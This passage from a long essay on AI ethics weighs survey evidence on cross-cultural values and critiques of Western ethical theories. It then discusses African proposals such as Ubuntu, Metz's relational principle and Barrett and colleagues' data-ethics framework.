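Country made only a small difference. On a scale where 0 means a model predicts choices no better than a coin toss and 1 means it predicts them perfectly, the basic model scored 0.025. Adding both country and setting raised the score to only 0.036. Setting could matter as much as country, since the medical setting raised the weight people gave to non-maleficence by about as much as being in China lowered it.

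Carroll and colleagues also sorted the participants into four groups by their choices. The largest group, which they called "ethically disengaged", made up 47% of participants and showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. They estimated that it included about 64% of the Chinese participants and 35% of the Australians. Age, gender, attitude to AI and self-rated knowledge of AI did not predict which group a person belonged to. Country predicted the answers better than these traits did, but not well.

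It is unclear how much of the Chinese result reflects culture. A person who clicked at random would also end up in the "disengaged" group, and the Chinese participants came from a different online panel, whose members may have answered less carefully. Translation may also have affected the result. The Chinese heading for "non-maleficence" means roughly "without malice", which is narrower than avoiding harm, although the description beneath it did mention unintentional harm. The other three countries are all Western, so the experiment provides no evidence about Africa, Latin America or the rest of Asia.

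### Larger surveys

The largest academic survey covers many more countries, but its question is broader. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. Respondents judged whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was among the leading predictors of a favourable answer in every country.

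Flanders and Nungsari then sorted people into 11 profiles by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. In each profile, between 49% and 62% of those who had an opinion thought AI was good for humanity, and most of the variation was within profiles. Knowing that someone is religious and traditional, for instance, doesn't help much in predicting whether they welcome AI. The survey didn't ask which principles AI should follow, so people who gave the same answer may have wanted very different rules.

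Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written answers about how an AI model should behave. The most common request, from 49%, was for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%. Some differences followed region, but others of similar size followed gender and education. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness, men were about 13 points less likely than women to ask for a helpful or friendly model, and people with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. The regional results are tentative because the researchers tested many combinations without predicting the results in advance, and some differences would appear by chance. The participants were English-speaking online workers, few of them from the Global South.

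In several surveys, people in many countries worried about AI being wrong. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), participants in every country considered an inaccurate result more harmful than no result. More than 20% in each country also thought that AI should never depict some aspects of culture, such as religious artefacts. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. Unreliability was their most common worry, at 27%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22%. They had already chosen to use Claude, so they do not represent their countries.

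This agreement is real, but it doesn't favour any ethical theory, because a utilitarian, a Kantian and a Confucian would all want a medical chatbot to be accurate. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) comes closer to testing agreement on a whole set of rules. It reports that over 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, and that OpenAI changed the document where they disagreed. But people who accept a document that a company shows them might have written a different one themselves.

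### Where interviews and surveys agree and clash

Both methods show that people can use the same word for different things. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, many people who asked for truthfulness wanted correct facts, while others wanted expert consensus, a range of viewpoints, or unpopular claims. These meanings can conflict, as can the readings of privacy and fairness that Oguine and colleagues describe. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did not link the meanings of truthfulness to particular regions, so people within one country may disagree about them as much as people in different countries do.

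The interviews and surveys disagree most clearly about community. Oguine and colleagues' interviewees named community, respect and collective well-being as values that the usual frameworks neglect. In the choice experiment, solidarity came last overall, and Chinese participants did not give it significantly more weight than others. Only two of the 1,500 people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's sample asked for anything the researchers coded as collaboration or collectivism. However, the surveys are weak evidence against the interviewees' views, because they reached few people in Africa and none of them sought Māori views. The choice experiment also described solidarity in terms of workers' rights and a social safety net, which is quite different from a family deciding together about its data.

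*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) found that its participants in Bangladesh, mostly students, were concerned about biased outcomes and wanted accountability, inclusivity and control for users. All of these would be familiar to people who write Western guidelines. The three Bangladeshi experts whom Oguine and colleagues interviewed may still be right about farmers or older villagers, whom a survey of students would miss.

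The results for privacy depend heavily on how researchers ask. Privacy came first when Carroll and colleagues offered it in a list, but only 2% of the people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's sample asked for it unprompted. This is partly because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale asked how a model should behave, while many people think of privacy as the responsibility of the company that runs the model. A list also hides differences in meaning, since a person who wants to protect her family's reputation and another who wants to protect his bank details would both choose "privacy".

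Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people in several countries to explain a value that they all accept. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a study that did this with members of the public in Nigeria, Germany and Japan. All three groups wanted AI in education to be accessible. To the Nigerians, "accessible" meant that the output should be of good quality, while to the Germans and the Japanese it meant that the system should adapt to each learner. On this question, the division was not between the West and everyone else.

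## The critics' arguments and the replies

Reviews and surveys can show how common Western theories are, but not whether their prevalence matters. If every author at FAccT relied on Kant, and Kant was right, the field would be narrow but not mistaken. Critics therefore also argue that the theories leave out something important, or that neglecting other traditions is unjust in itself. Their main arguments, which a reader can accept or reject separately, concern abstraction, individualism, power over knowledge, and poor fit with local conditions.

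### Abstraction

Birhane and colleagues argue that Western ethicists, from deontologists to consequentialists, look for principles that hold in every time, place and culture. To find them, they set aside facts about particular people, such as their race, history and how much power they have. But these facts largely determine whom an algorithm harms, so someone who reasons from the principles alone is likely to overlook the people who suffer most.

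One example from Birhane and colleagues is a paper that used a mathematical model to study affirmative action in American college admissions and explicitly did not account for past inequity. They object that this omission separates the policy from the unjust history behind it.

A general measure can hide harm to one group. Suppose that a car's camera system encounters 1,000 pedestrians and fails to detect 18 of the 900 with light skin (2%) and 10 of the 100 with dark skin (10%). The overall error rate is 2.8%, close to the rate for light-skinned people, although the system is five times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person.

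Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, cites research that found a difference of this kind in real systems. Birhane recommends relational ethics, which starts from people's relationships and puts the needs of those most harmed first. Birhane also argues that these people are better placed than engineers to recognise the harm, drawing on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's distinction between knowledge from books and wisdom from experience. Birhane holds that equal error rates would not be enough, because developers should also ask what the system is for and who benefits from it.

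The strongest reply is that nobody can call a harm unjust without relying on a general principle. The gap between 2% and 10% is a fact, but a critic who calls it unfair needs a standard, such as that a person's risk of being run over should not depend on skin colour, and that standard is as universal as any of Kant's principles.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a harder case, in which a bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. The minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, and others would call it biased because it adds to racial inequality in wealth, even if they agreed on every fact about the applicants'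 lives. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on medical imaging, likewise concludes that a bias is a problem only if it is inequitable, so doctors need some account of equity before they can decide which biases to remove.

Birhane replies that relational ethics is "not a call to relativism". Birhane objects to final answers and argues that people should keep their definitions of fairness partly open to revision. Birhane and colleagues also accept that abstraction can be useful and that the line between abstract and concrete is often unclear.

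This answer is reasonable, but it brings the critics close to some of the philosophers they criticise. Rawls thought that people should adjust both their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. The rule that designers should start with those most harmed is a general principle, and it resembles Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The search for universal principles is also not peculiar to the West. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who has worked for many years in South Africa, defends a single principle of right action that draws on African ideas about relationships. In *Cross-cultural and applied ethics in the light of a relational moral theory*, he argues that this principle is better than standard versions of utilitarianism and Kantianism.

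The argument from abstraction is therefore a stronger objection to careless use of principles than to principles themselves. It has some force against classic utilitarianism, which values equality between groups only for its good effects, as in the loan example. But many deontologists would object to the camera system's unequal error rates even if equalising them had no further benefits.

### Individualism and relational autonomy

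A second group of critics object that Western theories treat a person as a separate individual whose moral status comes from the ability to reason. AI can damage relationships and communities without overriding any individual's choice, so a theory that covers only individuals and their choices will miss some of the harm.

Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), argues that AI development has depended on the traditional Western view of personhood as rationality. Wright, in *Research summary* (2020), explains that, in Mhlambi's view, police who use predictive policing treat a person as a set of data points, apart from the community, which weakens both. Mhlambi's alternative is based on Ubuntu.

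Individual consent can fail to protect people. Suppose 900 of a neighbourhood's 1,000 residents agree to share their health data. An insurer learns from the data that illness is common there and raises everyone's premiums, including those of the 100 who refused. The insurer has not used the 100 people's data, so nobody has violated their consent. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a dominant liberal model in which privacy is a personal right to control one's data and consent is a single transaction. Under that model, the 100 have no obvious grounds for complaint. A utilitarian would count their higher premiums as a loss, however, so the case is an objection to relying on consent rather than to all Western theories.

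Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, focus on autonomy, which AI guidelines usually treat as rational self-determination. They propose relational autonomy instead, drawing on Ubuntu and Western moral philosophy. Tiribelli, in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*, adds that guidelines often reduce autonomy to such things as control over AI or the freedom to withdraw consent. Relational theorists argue that oppression can shape what people want as well as limit their options, so a choice that looks free may only reflect what an unjust society has taught someone to accept.

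The philosopher Catriona Mackenzie divides relational autonomy into three parts, and clicking "I agree" in a lending app provides none of them. A woman using the app needs real freedom and opportunities, such as her own phone and bank account. She needs the skills to work out what she wants and act on it. She also needs to regard herself as entitled to decide, which is difficult if her family and the bank treat her husband as the only person whose opinion counts.

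The weaker version of relational autonomy holds that people need upbringing, education and support to become autonomous, which no serious individualist denies. The stronger version holds that respectful relationships are part of what autonomy is, so a person without them is less autonomous whatever her abilities. This conflicts with the usual liberal view. It also carries a risk, because an official who thinks that oppression has distorted a woman's wishes may feel justified in ignoring them.

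One objection to the argument from individualism is that many Western philosophers have made the same argument. Hegel held that people become conscious of themselves as free only through recognition by others. Marx criticised theories of rights that treat people as isolated and self-interested. Communitarians such as Michael Sandel argued that Rawls ignores the attachments that make people who they are. Care ethicists, including Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, start with the relationship between the person giving care and the person receiving it.

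Tiribelli acknowledges that communitarianism and feminist ethics are Western, but describes them as outside the mainstream. Birhane's sources include the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin and US Black feminism, as well as Ubuntu. *Against Relationality* (2023) objects that Birhane's method draws heavily on the Western sources Birhane blames. This would be a serious inconsistency if Birhane rejected everything Western, but Birhane says the boundary between rational and relational thought is fuzzy and some approaches bridge it.

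Metz (2015), in *How the West Was One*, gives the best defence of the regional labels. He argues that a label such as "Western" picks out features that have long been common in one region and less common elsewhere. Baseball is American in this sense, although Cubans and Japanese people play it and many Americans don't. Likewise, Western thought can be individualist even though Noddings, a Western philosopher, is not an individualist. Metz accepts that people can be wrong about which features are common in a region, and that these features may change.

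Metz applies this definition to theories of education. He says Western theorists usually value things inside the individual, such as autonomy, knowledge and self-esteem. He reviewed more than 65 texts on higher education in Africa, all written after the Second World War, and found that they put much more weight on developing society, supporting local culture and forming people who treat others well. He found no African thinker who praised knowledge for its own sake. His review supports the contrast in education, but it does not show how common individualism is in AI ethics. Showing that would require a similar review of AI papers.

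The labels may also be less stable than those for baseball and marsupials. In *The Lies That Bind*, Kwame Anthony Appiah describes Western culture as a modern construction, a "Plato-to-NATO" story that simplifies a complicated past. Western thought looks less individualist if Marx is central to that story.

Metz also criticises some of the critics for arguing that individuals cannot flourish alone. He calls this a "sociological banality", since even Hobbes knew that people depend on one another. The real disagreement is about what is valuable for its own sake. An individualist may value friendship because it makes each friend happier, while a communitarian values the friendship itself.

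In another reply to the objection, Kwak and Stefflbauer's *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South* points out that some Western theories about relationships still begin with individuals. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to others by principles that they could not reasonably reject. This makes morality a relationship between people who recognise each other as equals. But Scanlon counts only the objections of individuals when deciding whether someone can reasonably reject a principle. In the village clinic example, the council could object on behalf of each patient but not on behalf of the village.

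If Metz is right, the critics can say that AI ethics has adopted the more individualist part of Western thought, but researchers could correct this without looking outside that tradition. They could learn to value relationships from Noddings as well as from Ubuntu, though the two give different accounts of which relationships matter and why.

### Knowledge, power and decolonial AI

Some critics would still object if researchers took all their relational ethics from Noddings, because African and Indigenous people would have no part in deciding which ideas the field uses. This argument draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's theory of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers.

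Fricker distinguishes two main forms of epistemic injustice. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word less credit because of prejudice, as when a police officer disbelieves a witness because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain their experience because society lacks the concepts for it. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it had trouble explaining to employers, and sometimes to themselves, what was wrong. Kwak and Stefflbauer trace such gaps, which can arise even if nobody intends them, to the exclusion of less powerful people from politics, universities, law and journalism, where much of the shared vocabulary develops.

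Applied to AI ethics, the argument has two premises. First, non-Western traditions have little influence on the field's concepts because colonialism left Western institutions in charge, not because researchers have studied these traditions and found them mistaken. Second, excluding people's ideas for such a reason wrongs them as knowers. The conclusion is that AI ethics commits an epistemic injustice and continues part of colonial rule.

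In *Decolonizing the 'Ethics of AI'*, Piedra (2023) argues that the usual lists of AI principles are a prime example of "colonized" ethics, which hides other moral judgements and value systems. *Towards decolonising the ethics of AI in education* (2026) examines two foundational documents on AI in schools and concludes that they help build a Eurocentric value system.

Decolonial AI is a broader programme than a change of ethical theory. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) gives three reasons for it. The first is political, that AI strengthens the hold of digital capitalism. The second is ecological, that AI uses large amounts of energy and raw materials. The third is epistemic, that AI spreads Western values as if they were universal. Only the third is about whose ideas count. A utilitarian could condemn a polluting mine or an exploitative company without decolonial theory.

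The practical proposals also go beyond theory. Tiribelli cites Shakir Mohamed and colleagues, who would put the people most vulnerable to AI's harms at the centre of its design. Mohamed and his colleagues also want engineers to question the assumptions in their technical work and to learn from communities they would normally expect to teach.

The most forceful opponent of this way of thinking is Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian philosopher at Cornell University. In *Against Decolonisation*, Táíwò (2022) argues that "decolonisation" accurately describes the struggle for independence and its outcome, and that people who stretch the word further misidentify the causes of Africa's problems. He still considers colonialism's bad reputation justified, as Hull (2023) reports in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*.

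Táíwò uses "Decolonisation1" for self-government in politics and economics, and "Decolonisation2" for the demand that formerly colonised people also give up ideas, languages and institutions with a colonial past. According to *Against Decolonization*, a review essay on his book, he objects to Decolonisation2 because it fails to take African agency seriously. In his view, if Africans have considered an idea such as individual rights, changed it and used it for their own purposes, it is theirs as well. Telling them it is foreign denies that they can choose ideas for themselves. Táíwò says this repeats the racist belief "that Africans are permanent children", a phrase from his book quoted in *Against Decolonisation* (2023), by the campaign group Don't Divide Us.

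His argument is partly historical. In *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, a Times Higher Education interview, he says that Christian missions, whose leaders included Africans who had returned from abroad, brought modern ideas to West Africa in the early nineteenth century, and that colonial governments later obstructed these ideas. If he is right, a critic who treats everything modern as colonial credits the colonisers with ideas they tried to stop.

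Data ethics has similar cases. In a case brought by a Kenyan organisation, Kenya's High Court halted the introduction of new digital identity cards in 2021 because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data, as Kenyan law required. Individual data protection may have developed mainly in Europe, but here Kenyans used it to restrain their own government.

The critics can answer that they object to exclusion and need not reject anything to do so. The review essay contrasts Táíwò's view with a form of epistemic decolonisation that treats Africa and Africans as a legitimate source of authoritative knowledge. Africans could be such a source and also use Kant. Mollema takes the term "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe and uses it to mean removing borders, including those between bodies of knowledge. Removing those borders would give Africans more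 ideas to choose from.

This answer rebuts the charge that every decolonial critic denies African agency. Táíwò's objection holds against critics who reject ideas merely for being European, but it does not show that exclusion is harmless. Existing surveys don't settle whether AI ethics unfairly excludes other traditions. They show that few authors work in Africa and Latin America, but not why. The reason could be prejudiced reviewers, travel costs, the need to write in English or a lack of submissions. Comparing acceptance rates for papers of similar quality from different traditions would test for prejudice, although it would miss people who never submitted anything.

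The argument also combines two separate problems, wrongs to people and the neglect of traditions. A conference that turned away a Nigerian Kantian because of where she lived would wrong her, even though her paper contained no African philosophy. Accepting an American's paper on Ubuntu would bring an African idea into the conference without giving any African more influence.

### Frameworks that do not fit local conditions

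The remaining, more practical argument is that every ethical framework relies on assumptions about how people live, such as that each user has a phone or that regulators answer complaints. In much of the world these assumptions are false, as the Indian interviews showed, so frameworks built on them fail there and people need different ones.

The premises are well supported, but the last step is doubtful. As with the Indian examples, Western theories may only need better information about the facts. Suppose a mother who shares a phone with her two daughters accepts the terms of a health app, which then records all their searches. A Kantian who learns that the phone is shared will say that the daughters have not consented, and a utilitarian will count their loss of privacy.

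Tiribelli's own account partly supports this objection, since it attributes much of the trouble to oversimplified versions of principles such as autonomy. Fuller versions might remove the problem and still be Western. *AI Ethical Challenges* draws on interviews with 45 system developers in West Africa and describes the region as vulnerable to harm from imported AI. It attributes this vulnerability to unequal power in AI development, which is a problem even for people with the right moral theory.

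Another criticism, which Tiribelli reports from other AI ethicists, is that Western theories assume people decide rationally, when in reality they have limited time and information. This is a fair criticism of software that expects users to study 40 pages of terms, but it applies to Western users as much as to anyone else. It doesn't refute Kant, who held that people have a capacity to reason, not that they always use it well. Utilitarians can also take people's mistakes into account when predicting a policy's effects.

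To find out whether the theory is at fault, we can correct the facts and see whether the disagreement remains. The disagreement about the shared phone disappears. The village council, however, could know everything that the Kantian and the utilitarian know and still hold that the clinic's records belong to the village, and only this kind of disagreement gives people a reason to look for another theory.

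Critics reply, with good reason, that a theory affects which facts people look for. Someone who starts by thinking about families would ask at once who else uses the phone, but researchers who think of consent as something one user gives are unlikely to. This is a reason for research teams to include people trained in other traditions, though a few weeks of fieldwork might reveal the same facts.

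### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging an idea true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a poor source of chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the structure. Arguing that Kant's ethics is wrong for Kenya because he was an eighteenth-century Prussian commits this fallacy, and so does arguing that Ubuntu is right for Kenya because it is African. Táíwò criticises philosophers for the second mistake when he complains that they uncritically embrace whatever they find in indigenous African life.

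An idea's origin can still be relevant because it can show that people have too little reason to believe the idea. If all the philosophers who found a principle obvious came from similar backgrounds, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if people from many societies had reached the principle independently. This makes the principle less certain but doesn't show that it is false.

A theory's origins can also help readers work out what it means. Kant wrote that some races were inferior to others. The philosopher Charles Mills argued from such passages that Kant did not regard Black people and Native Americans as full persons, so his principle of respect for persons never included them. Pauline Kleingeld, a Kant scholar, replies that Kant gave up his racial hierarchy in the 1790s. Mills's argument concerns the content of Kant's theory, so it is not a genetic fallacy. But a modern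 Kantian can apply the principle to everyone, and it would be a genetic fallacy to reject that version because of what Kant believed.

The argument from individualism does not commit the fallacy, because it is an objection to the theories' claims about people and would be just as strong if Bentham and Kant had been Japanese. The argument from poor fit doesn't commit it either, because it concerns whether certain assumptions hold in a particular place.

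The argument from abstraction is fallacious only in some versions. Birhane and colleagues say that the search for universal principles has treated the privileged white man as the standard human being. If they mean that the principles overlook other people's needs, they can support this with examples. It would be fallacious to conclude that a principle is false because white men proposed it. Birhane's claim that marginalised people are better at recognising harm is also acceptable as advice about where to look for harm. It would not prove that every harm marginalised people report is unjust, and people from the same community may disagree about which harms are.

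The argument about knowledge and power is the most likely to involve the fallacy. Its form is sound if the conclusion is that the field has treated people unfairly, because that is a claim about history and institutions. It is fallacious if the conclusion is that privacy or autonomy is a mistaken value because colonial powers spread it. Critics could use Piedra's description of AI principles as "colonized" to argue for either conclusion, but it is evidence only for the first.

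### Replacing Western theories or adding to them

Critics also want different things. Hamm (2025), in *Designing for Whom?*, takes the most radical position, writing, "We do not need better frameworks. We need to break the frame open." Hamm objects even to consulting marginalised groups, because consultation often makes them express their views in the organisers' terms, for example by describing an elder's knowledge as data or a river as a resource. Hamm rejects the idea of one shared reality into which everyone must translate their values.

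This is a useful warning about how organisations run consultations, but it has a problem as a theory. Hamm also expects readers with different worldviews to agree that colonialism was unjust. If there are no shared standards, it is unclear why a defender of empire should accept that judgement.

Mollema worries that reformers will adopt the language of decolonisation and remove its revolutionary content. Mhlambi proposes relationality instead of rationality as the measure of personhood, which would replace a central part of Kant's ethics. Metz also wants to replace utilitarianism and Kantianism, but his reasons have little to do with their Western origin. He argues that his own principle gives better answers, as a Kantian might argue against a utilitarian.

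Other critics want to keep Western theories and add to them. Tiribelli calls for revising principles such as autonomy, not abandoning them. Kwak and Stefflbauer would combine analytic philosophy, which can give policymakers clear definitions of terms like "harm" and "responsibility", with Birhane's attention to communities. Birhane also co-wrote *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), which calls the inclusion of non-Western ideas a crucial precondition for progress in data justice. It also warns that when such efforts begin in Western universities, they can preserve the division between Global North and Global South that they are meant to overcome. Metz criticises Western theories but thinks that the West should become "less Western" and Africa less African, since each can learn from the other.

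Replacing a Western theory takes a stronger argument than adding a non-Western one. A critic who wants to add Ubuntu to the curriculum only has to show that it contains something valuable that students would otherwise miss, but one who wants to drop Kant has to show that his theory is wrong in a way that Kantians cannot repair. Arguments about unfair exclusion and poor fit do not show this. The strongest candidates for such a flaw are specific ones, such as that classic utilitarianism gives no weight to how harms are distributed, or that Scanlon refuses to count a group's objections.

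Added theories can conflict with the existing ones. The village clinic could decide to respect both individual consent and the council's authority. But 1,960 patients have consented and the council has refused, so the clinic still has to decide which prevails.

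## African proposals: Ubuntu and communal data ethics

Much African philosophy starts from the community, so it gives more weight to objections like the village council's than utilitarians and Kantians do. AI researchers borrow Ubuntu more often than any other African idea, and they usually explain it with the Zulu maxim "a person is a person through other persons".

The maxim describes how people become who they are, since nobody learns to speak or reason alone. It also sets a standard by which someone generous and hospitable is more of a person than someone selfish. Barrett and colleagues report that some African philosophers believe helping others achieve their goals makes the helper more of a person. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Thaddeus Metz's work lists customs that express the ideal: discussing a problem until everyone agrees, helping each other with the harvest, trying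 to reconcile offenders with their victims, and giving moral weight to ritual and tradition.

### Metz's principle of right action

Metz used this ideal of character to develop a principle of right action, which he defends at length in his book *A Relational Moral Theory*. On his view, an act is right if and only if it respects people as beings capable of relationships that combine identity and solidarity, a combination he calls harmony or friendliness. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and cooperate towards common goals. They show solidarity when they help one another out of sympathy and for one another's sake. Either can exist without the other, since colleagues may cooperate without caring about each other, and an anonymous donor may help people without sharing an identity with them.

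This is different from maximizing harmony. If a divided village could unite by turning on one unpopular man, persecuting him might increase total harmony. Metz's principle still forbids it, because the man is capable of friendship and his neighbours would be treating him as an enemy.

Like Kant, Metz gives each individual a dignity that others may not trade away. Kant grounds this dignity in the capacity to reason and choose one's own ends, while Metz grounds it in the capacity to relate to others. A woman with advanced dementia may be unable to plan or consent, but her daughter can still care for her and enjoy her company. A Kantian needs a further argument to explain the woman's moral standing, whereas Metz can point out that others can befriend her.

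The two theories also give different reasons for rejecting a false promise. Kant objects that the plan behind it could not be a universal law, while Metz can object that deceiving someone is the opposite of cooperating with her.

In *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, Calcott and Earp praise Metz's book for bringing African moral philosophy into conversation with Western analytic philosophy. Others think he gave up too much to do this. Many African thinkers support their ethics with beliefs about what exists, such as ancestors or a life force that runs through all things. Metz argues that no moral conclusion follows from such beliefs. In *How not to ground an African moral theory*, Flikschuh (2025) objects that Metz does something similar when he derives people's moral status from a property they have. She asks whether he rejects metaphysical foundations in general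 or only African ones. Her objection does not settle whether his principle is correct, but it makes it less clear how far his theory represents African thought.

### Why AI should not maximise utility

In *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility*, Metz applies African values to machines. He describes utilitarianism as probably the dominant view of how to program them, although Tolmeijer and colleagues found more deontological systems than consequentialist ones. His four reasons for rejecting utilitarianism concern human dignity, group rights, putting family first, and self-sacrifice. He uses invented cases to show how each can conflict with maximising well-being.

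If a system that runs a drug trial could save ten future patients by hiding a fatal risk from one volunteer, weighing the lives saved against the life lost would justify hiding it, even though doing so would fail to respect the volunteer's dignity.

Suppose an AI model can imitate the sacred songs of a people with 1,000 members. If it did, each member would lose 50 units of well-being, and each of a million listeners would gain 0.1. The total gain of 100,000 units is twice the total loss of 50,000, so a utilitarian machine would produce the imitations. Someone who thinks the people has a group right to control its sacred songs would refuse to produce them, however many listeners there were.

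Someone who puts family first would object to a household robot that maximised well-being, because it would leave the grandmother in its care whenever it could do slightly more good for a stranger next door.

Metz acknowledges that self-sacrifice is the surprising item, because critics usually complain that utilitarianism requires too much of it. But some sacrifices that many people admire are wrong by utilitarian standards. If a father gives up 10 units of utility so that his daughter can gain 8, the total falls by 2, and a machine that maximised utility would advise him against it.

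Utilitarians can reply that these calculations leave out long-term effects. For example, nobody would volunteer for trials if machines hid the risks, and families often know best what their members need. Such effects may well change the totals, but the protection would then depend on the totals, which is what Metz objects to. Kantians agree with Metz about dignity, but he differs from them more clearly on family and group rights, which are not part of Kant's two tests.

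### Applications to AI

Mhlambi argues that the harms AI causes, particularly through automated decisions, essentially violate the relational personhood that Ubuntu describes. Historically, as Barrett and colleagues recount, European colonisers judged Africans against a standard of rationality, declared them incapable of reason and used this to justify ruling them. A system that ranks people by a score can repeat this pattern on a smaller scale. For example, a lender's algorithm may reject a market trader because she has no bank records, although the members of her savings club could all vouch for her.

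Mhlambi's description fits this case better than some others. For example, it fits less well when a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose, because that harms her whatever happens to her relationships.

*The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022) makes the more modest proposal that Ubuntu should guide how people apply the existing international principles. For example, the European framework AI4People interprets justice to include correcting past wrongs and sharing the benefits of AI, but a few rich countries still receive most of the wealth. The paper argues that the justice principle needs instructions for including the people whose resources made the technology possible, such as those in Congo, whose cobalt goes into electronics.

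They also distinguish three ways in which data systems fail people. The "uncounted" are in no database. The "unaccounted" are only partly recorded, perhaps because they can't afford to go online much. The "discounted" are in the databases but have too little money to interest companies or governments. Better data would help the uncounted and the unaccounted, but the discounted could still go without services even if the dataset were perfectly representative.

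Gwagwa and colleagues accept that communitarian ethics is not unique to Africa and say that Ubuntu resonates with the golden rule. They expect part of the benefit to be symbolic, because using an African value would help include Africans in the debate. Ubuntu's overlap with other ethical traditions makes their proposal easy to accept but also limits it. If Ubuntu only helps people carry out principles they already hold, it is unclear what it adds when those principles conflict.

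*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) uses Ubuntu to describe trust as a moral relationship between the people who make a system and those who live with it. Regulators such as the European Commission instead treat trustworthiness as a property of the system, which developers can design and auditors can check. In the Ubuntu view, makers have a duty to act with goodwill and meet reasonable expectations, and users have a duty to be willing to make themselves vulnerable. Distrust can be a reasonable response to past mistreatment rather than a mistake to correct through public relations.

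They propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means explaining from the start what a system is for and why its makers designed it that way. Their main example is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists help decide which data the developers use and what counts as success, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. Patients can control later uses of their data without losing care. Doctors see how often the system fails. If it recommends the wrong antibiotic and a patient suffers, the team has to admit the failure, find the cause and work to repair the relationship.

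Software designers already know many of these steps, and a Kantian or a utilitarian could support them. Ubuntu's contribution is clearest in the duty to repair a relationship, which goes beyond fixing the software. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that their model is theoretical and that they have no way to measure whether it increases trust.

### Barrett and colleagues' framework

Barrett and colleagues took a broader approach, collecting 50 documents on African philosophy, information ethics, AI ethics and technology design. The first author began with *The African Philosophy Reader*, searched academic databases, followed citations and asked other scholars for recommendations. She then marked passages that expressed a moral value of sub-Saharan communities and sorted them into themes, which produced six major principles divided into 19 minor ones.

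| Principle | An example practice | A case they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge power asymmetries | Set up agencies to deal with citizens' doubts about new technology | Mining for electronics in the Democratic Republic of Congo |
| Assert data self-determination | Let communities manage their data, for example through data trusts | Masakhane, a collective that builds software for African languages |
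| Invest in local data institutions and infrastructures | Develop a procedure for assessing an algorithm's effects | Rwanda's statistics institute, which drew up its own data standards |
| Utilise communalist practices | Hold reconciliation processes that give power to the people harmed | Metz's criticism of utilitarian AI |
| Centre communities on the margins | Build AI for the needs of remote areas, such as farming and health care | BACE, a start-up that developed face recognition for Ghana |
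| Uphold the common good | Appraise imported technology before using it | A Covid-19 chatbot in Kinyarwanda, built with German support |

The face recognition case shows how the principles go beyond fairness measures. BACE collected images from local people so that its system would recognise Black faces more accurately, which should reduce the gap in error rates. Barrett and colleagues still ask whether the company checked that the community wanted to use face recognition to identify itself, because the system met a need of financial institutions.

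Only one person did the coding, so there is no agreement score like the one Birhane and colleagues reported for their survey of conference papers. Another reader might have found a different number of principles. The first author describes herself as a Jamaican-American who reads only English, and the team warns that the framework is an introduction, not a systematic review. The framework is better evidence of what African data ethicists have argued than of how many Africans agree with them.

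She then checked which of the 19 minor principles appeared in seven other frameworks. A framework for Indigenous data had the most, with 13. AI4People and the review of guidelines by Jobin and colleagues had 11 each. Feminist, Central Asian and Black American frameworks had 10 each, and an Islamic framework had six. None of the seven covered remote and rural communities.

Barrett and colleagues describe this as similar coverage, but "partial" might be a better word, since the seven frameworks contained 71 of 133 possible matches (53%). The two frameworks closest to the Western mainstream matched the African principles slightly better than several of the alternatives did. But the comparison is one-sided. Its codebook was the African framework, so it missed any ideas in the other frameworks that the African one lacked.

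According to the paper's text, all seven frameworks discussed the common good and designing by consensus. According to the description of its results table, all seven discussed the common good and reciprocity, but six discussed consensus.

Even shared values differ in meaning across the frameworks. According to Barrett and colleagues, the other frameworks usually mention the common good in abstract terms. The African documents focus on who has already been harmed and what others owe them, and call for both recognition of Africans' humanity and material repair. This view of the common good conflicts with classic utilitarianism, which gives past wrongs no weight of their own, but not with Kant's ethics. The documents even use some of Kant's language when they reject using individuals merely as a means to get data work done.

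### African ethics beyond Ubuntu

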